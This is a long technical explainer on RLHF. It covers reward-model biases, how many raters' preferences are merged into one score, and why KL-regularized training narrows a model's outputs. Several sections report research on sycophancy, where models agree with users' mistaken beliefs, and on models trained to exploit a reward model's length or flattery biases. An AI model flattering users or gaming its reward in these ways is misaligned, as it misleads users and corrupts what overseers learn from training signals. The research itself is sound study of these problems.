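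Changing the training data can change these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues created 1,500 extra comparisons in which a padded, jargon-heavy or vague response was labelled the worse one, and trained the reward models further on a set that included them. The models then chose the longer response 45% of the time, down from 60%, the jargon-heavy response 23% of the time, down from 48%, and the vague response 39% of the time, down from 61%. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell by about 0.9% on average.

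Removing one bias can lead a model to exploit another, though. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Beigi and colleagues trained a model to exploit a reward model's bias towards either length or flattery. Training on one also increased the other. A developer who penalises long answers may therefore get shorter ones that flatter more, depending on what else the reward model favours.

### Agreement with the user

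Agreement with the user is the most studied feature in this group. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model affirms what a user believes at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Perez and colleagues documented sycophancy in 2022 and found that it tended to increase with model size. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues traced part of it to preference data. After they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities, raters were still more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

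Bharadwaj and colleagues later tested preferences for an agreeable tone, as distinct from agreement with a mistake. They used 100 invented questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, which suggests no clear preference, and reward models chose it slightly less often. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing people with these judges would therefore have introduced a preference for agreeable answers that the human raters did not show.

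Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied agreement with false claims. They worked out when raters' choices produce a reward that favours agreement. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one matter. For each such pair, take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, and average them:

B = average of log( P / (1 − P) ), where P is the chance that agreement beats correction

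If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the reward favours agreement on average when B is positive and correction when B is negative. If the fit is imperfect, B also has to be far enough from zero to outweigh the error. A few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 60% to 40% in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. Each mild preference contributes 0.41 and the strong one contributes −4.6, so B is slightly negative and the reward favours correction, even though most raters chose agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

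Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with users. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 responses to each prompt that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the responses with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then had a model write several responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses increased the share of sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others.

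*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models for bias towards agreeing with the user, using only questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest before the user suggested anything. This rules out failure to identify the correct answer as the reason a model favours a wrong one. The paper classes the remaining agreement bias among those that are hard to fix with simple corrections to the model's internal representations.

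It is less clear why raters would reward agreement with a mistake. They may find a supportive answer kinder, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect of shared misconceptions is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. OpenAI added ratings of this kind, users' thumbs-up clicks, to the reward for its GPT-4o update, which it later withdrew.

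### What raters see and what they are told

Bharadwaj and colleagues asked online raters to compare pairs of responses, telling them to expect a task of three to four minutes and to pay close attention to "the content and formatting". Raters could declare a tie and had to justify their choice in writing. They earned $1 per submission, about $15 an hour, and could judge at most three pairs per study.

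*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a set of more than 233,000 comparisons from five countries, collected under different conditions. Raters chose among four responses and earned between $28 and $90 an hour. They went through a training phase and attention tests, and people audited their written explanations. Neither study varied time, pay or instructions while keeping everything else the same, so neither can show how much hurried raters rely on length or layout. Mentioning formatting in the instructions might itself have helped the structured answers win.

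Raters may not follow the written guidelines they are given. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the rater was a language model, Gemma, which labelled preferences using the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's labels gave it a positive weight. One proposed fix is to constrain the reward model during fitting so that it can't give undesirable features a positive weight, but this only works for features someone has thought to list.

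The format of the task also affects which responses raters favour. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) warns that side-by-side comparison tends to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers, and recommends collecting ratings and written evaluations as well. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, suggests that response speed may also influence their choices, since a fast answer may seem more fluent or reliable. The position of an answer can matter even more when a model replaces the human rater. In one simulated set-up in *PRISM-X* (2026), the response listed first ranked best in 44.9% of trials and the response listed fourth in 7.2%.

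### Responses that nobody rates

Raters can choose only among the responses they are shown, and in most projects a language model wrote them. Suppose one in a hundred of a model's texts to Sam jokes about the cancellation. A rater who sees two responses has about a 2% chance of seeing a joke, and one who sees four has about a 4% chance. Even if every rater liked the joke best, that preference would seldom appear in the data, and the reward model would have to extrapolate the joke's score from other kinds of response.

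Zhang, Milli and colleagues wrote 60 everyday prompts and prepared responses that expressed contrasting values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. About 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among the responses, and each type had substantial support in every country.

The team then sampled sets of four responses to the same prompts from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response expressing traditional values, and only 30% contained one expressing security-focused, or "survival", values. Raising the temperature, which mostly changes wording, did not reliably increase either share.

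The models could write the missing responses but rarely did so by default. When the team asked a single model for four responses at once that represented "diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60% and the share with a survival response to 53%, although the prompt named neither value.

Another experiment tested whether this affects what a model can learn from preference data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, an existing dataset, and had GPT-4o play a rater who always preferred one value. Only the source of the responses changed: ordinary samples from one model, ordinary samples from 21 models, or sets of deliberately varied responses from one model. They then trained Llama models on the rater's choices and checked how often the new responses expressed the chosen value better than the original model's.

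Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples won only about half the time, so training had taught them almost nothing about the preference. Models fine-tuned on the varied sets won about 70% to 90% of the time. Training on samples from 21 models worked much less well than training on varied sets from a single model. The same GPT-4o judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so its mistakes affected both, and the exact win rates may not match those human judges would give. But the judge was the same in all three conditions, so the difference probably came from the choice of responses.

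The limit applies again during reinforcement learning. Song (2026) explains in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that training acts only on sampled responses. In RLHF those responses are the model's own, so if it almost never writes the joke to Sam, the reward model almost never scores one, and even a very high score would have few chances to make jokes more common. Some developers instead use responses from stronger models, which can include answers the model would rarely write, but training on text unlike the model's own can make the reward signal less reliable.

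## Whose preferences survive when many ratings become one score?

A reward model gives each response a single score, even when the raters it learned from disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the response most raters prefer can receive a lower score than another response.

### How one score combines raters who disagree

Suppose raters rank three texts that cancel dinner with Sam. Text A jokes about it, text B apologises warmly, and text C only cancels. The 60% of raters who enjoy the joke rank A over B over C, and the 40% who find it rude rank B over C over A. The table shows how often raters prefer each text to each of the others.

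| Text | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (joke) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B (apology) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C (bare cancellation) | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to either alternative, but B has the highest average, so B gets the highest score. The average is known as the Borda count, after an election rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower:

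Borda count of response a = average, over the other responses b, of P(a preferred to b)

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the others. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted average win rate equals the one in the data. A higher score always gives a higher predicted average, so the two rankings must agree.

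In the example, B's fitted score is about 0.31 above A's, and C's is about 1.24 below A's. From these scores, the reward model predicts that 58% of raters will pick B over A, but only 40% do. More data would not correct the error, because no three scores can reproduce all the win rates. A beats B and C equally often, which would require B and C to have the same score, but every rater prefers B to C.

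The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any response any score, and raters who see every pair equally often. Relaxing the last assumption can change the winner. If raters saw A and B together more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would score highest. If they never saw C, A would lead B by about 0.41. Whether A or B wins can therefore depend on whether raters see C, even though C is nobody's favourite, and that depends on which responses the developers sample.

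B is a reasonable winner. Every rater puts it first or second, while 40% put the joke last, and a chatbot that offends 40% of its users may have a poor default. But the example shows how a reward model can end up scoring a response that nobody minds higher than one that most people like best. The score only ranks the texts. How much probability the lower-ranked ones keep depends on the training that follows, where the KL penalty can weaken minority preferences further.

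### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which response a rater prefers but not how much the difference matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that reading about it lowers the benefit by one unit for each of the 80% who are well off and raises it by twenty units for each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, but raters choose the answer without it 80% of the time, so that answer scores about 1.4 higher.

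Another of their results explains why the large benefit counts for so little. A response's Borda count equals its average percentile in the raters' own rankings of the possible responses. A student who desperately needs one answer can do no more than rank it first. In a synthetic test, the responses with the highest average value were worth a great deal to half the raters and nothing to the other half. The learned scores followed the Borda count, which places such responses near the middle.

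Scores rank responses by average benefit if raters' differences from the average follow the same distribution for every response. Jokes probably break this condition, since people differ more about them than about plain cancellations. No method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit, however many comparisons it has. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong feelings would give a small group with extreme preferences more influence.

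The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like the joke pretended to rank the apology last, the averages would become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and the joke would win. To do this deliberately, raters would need to know roughly how others were voting, and paid raters who each see only a few pairs seldom know that. A coordinated campaign among a chatbot's users would be more likely to succeed.

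Opposing instructions can produce the same kind of hidden disagreement as opposing tastes. In some comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful response, and in others they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets has no information about which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 25% for one trained on both. The combined model therefore only partly reflected each set of preferences.

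The conflict became visible in a model trained to predict a spread of scores for each response. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together. An ordinary reward model predicts a single score per response, so it doesn't show this conflict.

### Reward models and disputed responses

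Averaging raters' choices is harmless when they disagree only through carelessness, because the errors tend to cancel out. But *Diverging Preferences* sorts the disagreements in human-labelled datasets into ten categories and attributes most of them to other causes, such as response style or a task that leaves too much open. The dinner prompt, for example, leaves open how well the sender knows Sam, so one rater may imagine a close friend and another a colleague.

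Most preference datasets have too few ratings per response to show such splits. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each item. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot, 58% of them requests for creative content. The dataset is best known for measurements of how similar models' answers are, but it also includes 31,250 human judgements on responses to 50 of the queries. For each of these queries, people rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs. They often disagreed, and for some pairs the votes spread almost evenly from "much better" to "much worse".

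Jiang and colleagues then compared people's average rating of each response with the scores of six reward models and four LLM judges (GPT-4o and the open model Prometheus, each with two sets of instructions). They repeated the comparison on the responses that divided people most, using several definitions of disagreement. The table gives average rank correlations for two of those definitions, taken from the paper's October 2026 revision. Entropy measures how widely the ratings spread, and the minority share is the proportion of raters who did not give the most common rating.

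| Responses compared | Reward models | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 120 most disputed, by entropy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 60 most disputed, by entropy | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 30 most disputed, by entropy | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| 120 most disputed, by minority share | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 60 most disputed, by minority share | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 30 most disputed, by minority share | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models' agreement with people drops substantially where raters disagree, however disagreement is defined. The table supports this when disagreement is measured by entropy, but the reward models show no drop when it is measured by minority share. A correlation from 30 responses also has a margin of error of more than 0.3, so the bottom figure in each group is weak evidence for or against a drop.

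Correlations fall more clearly in the paired comparisons. Across all 500 pairs, the correlation with people's preferences was 0.40 for the reward model from the Tülu 3 project and 0.24 for GPT-4o when it judged overall quality. Among the 325 most disputed pairs, they fell to 0.17 and 0.03.

Some of this fall would occur even if the models judged disputed responses as well as any others. When people split evenly over a pair, their average preference is close to zero, so a set of disputed pairs has little variation to predict. The same applies to single responses whose ratings cover the whole scale, since their averages are all near the middle. An analysis that matched disputed and undisputed items on their average ratings would be more convincing.

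Jiang and colleagues also looked at responses that people rated about equally good. They argue that a reward model should score such responses alike, because otherwise training will favour one of them without good reason. The reward models' correlation with human ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.10 when they picked the most similar 40% of ratings from the whole pool, but only to 0.30 when they picked the most similar ratings within each prompt. The within-prompt figure is more relevant to training, which compares the rewards of responses to the same prompt.

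Even a high correlation with the average rating would be little evidence of whose preferences survive. A reward model could match every average exactly and still give the same score to a response that everyone rated 3 and one that half the raters gave 1 and the other half gave 5. The evidence that people disagree about open-ended responses is strong, and the overall correlation of about 0.33 is low. It is less certain that reward models do especially badly on the responses people disagree about.

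### Opinions before and after post-training

Opinion surveys allow a more direct check on outputs, because researchers know how people answered. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) put questions from US opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some were base models, and others were further trained on human feedback. It measured how closely each model's spread of answers matched the US public's. OpenAI's feedback-trained text-davinci-003 matched the public less closely than the base model davinci.

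These models are now of historical interest, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training because the feedback-trained group included models adapted by supervised learning as well as by reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's models differed in other ways too. Later work still points in the same direction. *More Is Not More* (2026) says earlier studies found that alignment training substantially narrows the range of opinions. It adds that simulated survey answers vary less than people's, even when each prompt describes a respondent's demographic background. The four small models that Skobelev and colleagues compared with three surveys mostly fit this pattern, but that comparison can't show when the variety disappeared because it included no base models.

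*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares matched pairs of base and post-trained models on playing one survey respondent at a time and on estimating how a whole population would answer. It reports that the two kinds of model have different strengths. This affects how to interpret the older results, because a narrower range of answers does not necessarily mean that a model has lost information about public opinion. A model that gives the same opinion whenever it plays a respondent may still be able to say, if asked, that the public is split 60 to 40.

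The format of the question also affects the comparison. In the respondent task, the models answer in free text without seeing the multiple-choice options. Base models continue a dialogue between an interviewer and a participant, while post-trained models are told to play a participant with a given background. An LLM judge then assigns each answer to an option. Its agreement with an expert, corrected for chance, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect, so the judge's errors could obscure small differences between models.

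*More Is Not More* also tested 100 open-ended questions from real users on seven chat models. Adding one sentence about an occupation to the prompt produced most of the extra variety in opinions that longer descriptions of a person could produce. Further demographic details did not reliably increase variety, and on some models they reduced it. A short addition to the prompt could therefore still bring out opinions that are rare by default, but users have to know to ask for them.

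### Who the raters are

If the rater pool leaves out a group, the reward model is trained on none of that group's ratings. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) describes the raters for one Anthropic model as mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US Census. Most of the feedback was in English. The developers also used written principles that encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the US, so the raters were not the only influence on its outputs.

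Infinity-Chat's 2,296 raters had to have English as their first language and at least a high-school education. They came from 38 countries, but 85% were from the US, the UK or Canada. The disagreement in the dataset is therefore among a fairly narrow group, and a broader one might have disagreed more.

PRISM, the dataset that supplied prompts for Zhang, Milli and colleagues' experiment on varied responses, was designed to record who prefers what. About 1,500 people from 75 countries held roughly 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. They also answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from a model. Each rating is linked to an anonymised person, so researchers can check whether the same people keep objecting to the same kind of response. In the example of the three texts to Sam, such a record would show that the same 40% of raters consistently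 dislike the joke. With only a pooled list of wins and losses, researchers couldn't tell this apart from each rater choosing at random with those odds. PRISM's conversations are mostly in English too, so its range of languages is narrower than its range of nationalities.

A more representative pool of raters changes the ratings but not the rule that combines them. In the example, both groups have their full share of the ratings, and the reward model still ranks one text first for everyone. With records like PRISM's, developers can train on several sets of preferences separately, but only if they keep the link between each rating and the person who gave it.

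### Several views in one answer

Researchers who sample a model many times and count the different answers may miss variety within each answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that post-training moves variety from across responses to within each one. They call different views across samples "distributional pluralism" and several reasonable views within one answer "Overton pluralism". If a base model says yes in half its samples and no in the other half, and the chat model always explains the case for both answers, a user who asks once learns more from the chat model.

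Lake and colleagues mainly compared Meta's Llama 2 7B base model with Llama 2 Chat. They used 434 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and 50 open-ended ones, such as who the greatest woman in history is. On the contested questions, the average word overlap between two responses to the same prompt rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, so the range of outputs narrowed by that measure. But the chat model's responses were about eleven times as long, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness 4.8 out of 5, against 2.2 for the base model's.

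Next, they looked for useful content that the chat model had lost. They drew five base-model responses to each open-ended question and had GPT-4 rate how helpful each one was and how fully a chat response covered its content. The base-model responses with the most content missing from the chat response were generally unhelpful, and the chat response mostly covered the helpful ones.

For the contested questions, GPT-4 sorted five responses per question into yes, no, both sides, or neither. Most base-model responses took one side, while the chat model presented both sides much more often. The chat model's five responses to each question were also more consistent. Lake and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent loss of diversity comes from removing bad answers and combining good ones.

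A further comparison supports part of this. When the base model's prompt included three example questions with good answers, its word overlap rose to 0.23 on the contested questions and from 0.11 to 0.24 on the open-ended ones, where the chat model's overlap was 0.34. So between a third and a little over half of the increase from the base model to the chat model appeared without any change to the weights, because the model was answering the question properly. Longer texts also tend to overlap more because they share more common words. Length can't explain everything, though, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the contested questions were about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's and overlapped more, at 0.45.

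Newer models sometimes give several answers even when the user asks for only one. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 132 of the 750 responses gave more than one. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all the metaphors in all the responses, but only 1.9 among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85% of which compared time to a river. The models compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in responses with several metaphors. Much of the variety was inside longer answers, as Lake and colleagues would predict, but five of the models produced most of the responses with several metaphors, and the other ten seldom gave users a choice.

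The argument works best for questions where a list of views is a good answer. It doesn't help when someone needs one finished piece of writing. A person cancelling on Sam can send only one text, and a story with four possible endings is not a substitute for four stories. Even for contested questions, a balanced summary that includes a view is different from a strong case by someone who holds it, and counting the view as "covered" either way ignores that difference.

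The test for lost content also depends on how GPT-4 rates helpfulness. If GPT-4 rates an unconventional response too low for the same reasons that reward models do, the analysis would count the loss of that response as quality control. Collecting separate ratings of the missing content from people with different views would test this. The main results come from one small model from 2023, so they don't show how much variety current models include in their answers.

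### Do 21 categories cover what people want?

Combining raters' preferences would be less of a problem if they differed in only a few ways. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, argue that a small set of categories covers most of what people want from a response. They started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, and kept 18,319 choices from short English exchanges in which the user picked a winner.

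The users hadn't given reasons, so GPT-4o inferred them from the two responses and the choice. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. Vodrahalli and colleagues kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the choices, and these contained more than 89% of the distinct preferences. A choice could have several reasons, and most had two. Clarity appeared in 48% of choices, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

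To check the inferred reasons, the team showed 50 people a question, both responses and the earlier user's choice, and asked them to select likely reasons from a list. More than 70% of the time, they selected the reason GPT-4o had generated, and they selected "other" only 8% of the time. This is fair evidence that the categories make sense to people. However, they were guessing why someone else had made a choice, and a list of five reasons leaves little need for "other".

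The result suggests that developers could describe preferences with a few readable labels instead of one opaque score. This might help because a single overall ranking conceals how models differ by category. When Vodrahalli and colleagues ranked the Chatbot Arena models separately for each category, GPT-3.5 came first for conciseness and GPT-4, the best model overall, came third. Google's PaLM 2 was sixth overall and fourteenth for conciseness.

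However, people who share a list of reasons can still disagree about which response is better. Two people can both care about thoroughness and conciseness but choose opposite responses because they weigh them differently. A reward model that scored all 21 categories perfectly would still need weights to produce one number, and choosing those weights would mean choosing between the same conflicting preferences. The weights also depend on the subject. Humour and originality mattered more to users asking about the arts, while those asking about computer science showed almost no interest in humour.

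The 1% cut-off also removes rare preferences by design, discarding 209 of the 230 categories. A preference held by one user in two hundred would be discarded, even if it mattered greatly to that user. Because the analysis covers choices rather than people, it can't show whether the discarded categories come from a few users who want the same unusual thing every time or from many users who occasionally want something different. If they come from a few users, a model trained on the common categories would repeatedly fail those same people.

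## Why does training against a reward concentrate probability on few answers?

In the example of three texts to Sam, the warm apology scored about 0.31 more than the joke. That ranks the apology first, but a model could follow the ranking and still send the joke four times in ten, or once in a million. Reinforcement learning turns the scores into probabilities, and with commonly used settings it can turn a small lead in score into a very large lead in probability.

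### The best achievable model

RLHF looks for the model π with the highest average reward after subtracting β times its KL divergence from the reference model π₀. For one prompt x, dividing this objective by β and writing out the divergence gives

E[ r(x, y)/β − log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

where the average is over the model's own responses y. Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

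E[ log( π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / π(y | x) ) ]

The product π₀ · e^(r/β) is not yet a set of probabilities, because it needn't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), gives a new model:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then equals log Z(x) − KL( π ‖ π* ). Training cannot change Z(x), which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best achievable model is π*. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof of an already known result. In *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course on post-training, Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference".

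Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible text. It cancels, however, when one response is compared with another:

log( π*(A) / π*(B) ) = log( π₀(A) / π₀(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss of diversity to this equation. When β is small, a slight difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability. When two answers have equal rewards, the last term vanishes and the best achievable model keeps any imbalance the reference model had between them. Both effects occur even with good data and correct optimisation.

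*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the penalty rules out mode collapse because no response drops to zero probability. This is mathematically correct, but a response can have a nonzero probability and still be too unlikely for users ever to see. GX-Chen and colleagues work out a case with a reward difference of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, a value they describe as common, in which the better-scoring response ends up more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

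### From 60:40 to 98:2

Suppose 60% of raters prefer text A to text B, the reward model has learned this exactly, and the reference model writes both equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At β = 1, the best achievable model writes A rather than B at odds of e^0.41, or 1.5 to 1, which matches the raters' 60:40 split. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, a split of roughly 98:2. The table gives A's share of the two texts for other splits among raters.

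| β | 51% of raters prefer A | 60% prefer A | 70% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With no penalty, a model gets the highest average reward by always writing A, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when a model virtually disregards a minority's preference. They stress that this can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

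The same calculation applies to the three texts to Sam, again assuming equal reference probabilities. At β = 1, the model would send the apology 51% of the time, the joke 38% and the bare cancellation 11%. At β = 0.1, it would send the apology 96% of the time, the joke 4% and the bare cancellation about once in several million. A low β therefore makes the joke rare, even though most raters liked it best.

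Whether a β of 0.1 is too low, though, depends on the scale of the rewards. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Reward models often overfit their training data, and Xiao and colleagues point out that β can partly correct scores that are on the wrong scale. The raters' split is also sometimes the wrong target. If 60% of raters recognise a correct answer and 40% prefer a wrong one, a model that reproduced the split would be wrong 40% of the time. Matching raters' proportions makes sense for texts to Sam or suggestions for a drink, where the minority is not mistaken.

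### Equal rewards keep the old imbalance

In training with verifiable rewards, every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong one 0. Suppose the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another. Because both solutions earn the same reward, the best achievable model keeps the 15:1 ratio at any value of β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model. Lowering β makes wrong answers less common but doesn't change the ratio between the two correct solutions.

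If the rarer response also has a higher reward, lowering β can help it. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case in which one response had a reward of 0.75 and a better one had a reward of 1, but the reference model wrote the better one only about a seventh as often. The two become equally likely when

β = (1 − 0.75) / 1.9 ≈ 0.13

where 1.9 is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. In the simulation, the lead changed hands between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts. Both responses stay common only around that value. At β = 0.1 the better response leads by less than 2 to 1, but at β = 0.01 it leads by about ten billion to 1.

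Xiao and colleagues attribute preference collapse mainly to the reference model's imbalance. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, and sampled two responses to each prompt. The reference model very often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since ten extra tokens with an average probability of one half make a response about a thousand times less likely.

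This finding is about exact texts, and the problem is less severe for meanings. The equation also holds for groups of responses, provided that all the texts in a group have the same score. If the reference model can phrase a joke in thousands of ways, the joke may be common even if each version is extremely rare. A thousand-to-one imbalance between two particular texts is therefore weak evidence of whether users will see jokes.

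### How typicality sharpens the distribution

Typicality bias can give two equally good responses different rewards. In the equation that Zhang, Yu and colleagues use for it, α is the weight on a response's log-probability under a base model. If that base model is also the reference model, putting their reward into the formula for π* gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · e^(q(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Among responses of equal quality, the last factor is the same for all, and training raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1. Lowering the temperature does the same thing to the probabilities of single tokens. The model's favourite phrasing becomes more of a favourite, although it is no better than the alternatives.

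With their estimate of 0.57 for α and a β of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. A 2:1 imbalance between two equally good answers then becomes 2^6.7 to 1, or about 100:1.

That figure is only an illustration, because 0.57 is the weight on the average log-probability per token. For a whole response of 100 tokens, the equivalent weight is 0.0057. This gives an exponent of 1.057, which raises the 2:1 imbalance to about 2.1:1. The average and the total are nearly the same for a one-word answer, but the estimate comes from much longer responses and may not apply there. Developers also tend to start from an SFT model rather than a base model. The push towards typical answers could therefore be strong or negligible.

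### Reward maximisation without a penalty

So far the penalty has looked like the source of the trouble, since it ties the model to a lopsided reference. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising average reward narrows a model's outputs even without one. They reduce the problem to a model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes, each with its own adjustable weight, and that improves its average reward in infinitely small steps. The odds between any two outcomes then change at the rate

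d/dt log( p_A / p_B ) = p_A · a_A − p_B · a_B

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Because each advantage is multiplied by its outcome's probability, a common answer with above-average reward gets a larger update than a rare answer with the same reward, and becomes more common still.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, which the model gives 20% and 10% of the time, and one wrong answer, which it gives 70% of the time. The average reward is 0.3, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.7. Training pushes each answer up by its advantage times its probability, which is 0.14 for the more common correct answer and 0.07 for the other, so the gap between them widens. Solving the equation for these updates shows that the odds between the correct answers grow from 2:1 to about 14:1 when the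 wrong answer is down to 1%, and to about 43:1 when it is down to 0.1%. The optimal model under a KL penalty would have kept the odds at 2:1.

The two results are compatible because one applies to training without a penalty and the other to training with one. Without a penalty, any mixture of the correct answers earns the maximum reward, so the final mixture depends on the route training takes. With a penalty, there is a single best model, π*, and the feedback loop affects only how training approaches it. Sinha and colleagues accept that a penalty opposes the loop, but argue that developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

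The paper's claim that collapse is inevitable, even with equal rewards, is stronger than the equation supports. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. In the example, the updates shrink as the wrong answer becomes less likely, so the odds of one correct answer over the other keep growing, but more and more slowly. The paper's abstract describes a different rule, in which the rate depends on the difference in rewards. Under that rule, the ratio between the two correct answers' probabilities would stay the same. A language model also doesn't have a separate weight for each response. Making one answer more likely changes the probabilities of many others, which could weaken or strengthen the loop.

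An experiment on a small grid shows the effect more directly. Two destinations had the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and only 7 to the other. Sinha and colleagues trained a model with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that scores each attempt against others at the same task, and added a bonus for unpredictability. The model ended up going to the destination with more routes almost every time. Insufficient exploration can't explain this, because the model had found both destinations early on.

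GX-Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the language model Qwen2.5-3B, with a reward of 1 for producing either "1" or "2" in the right format and 0 for anything else. They trained the model repeatedly with different random seeds and values of β. All but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty settled on a single number, mostly 1, to which the original model already gave a higher probability. Their formula explains why 1 stayed more likely than 2, but not why the other number disappeared, since equal rewards should have preserved the original odds. A feedback loop like the one Sinha and colleagues describe would help explain the disappearance, as would random drift during training.

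### Is the direction of the divergence to blame?

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions being compared. Suppose a target spreads its probability evenly over two groups of good responses, and a model writes only the first group, in the same proportions as the target. Reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), is then ln 2, or about 0.69. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), is infinite, because it averages over the target's responses and the model gives half of them zero probability. Textbooks therefore describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering.

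RLHF with the usual penalty minimises a reverse KL, as the derivation of π* shows. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the root cause of the narrowing. According to the paper, training reinforces the first high-reward solution it finds and then stops exploring. The paper also argues that the penalty towards the reference model limits how far the model drifts but doesn't stop it from settling on one good solution.

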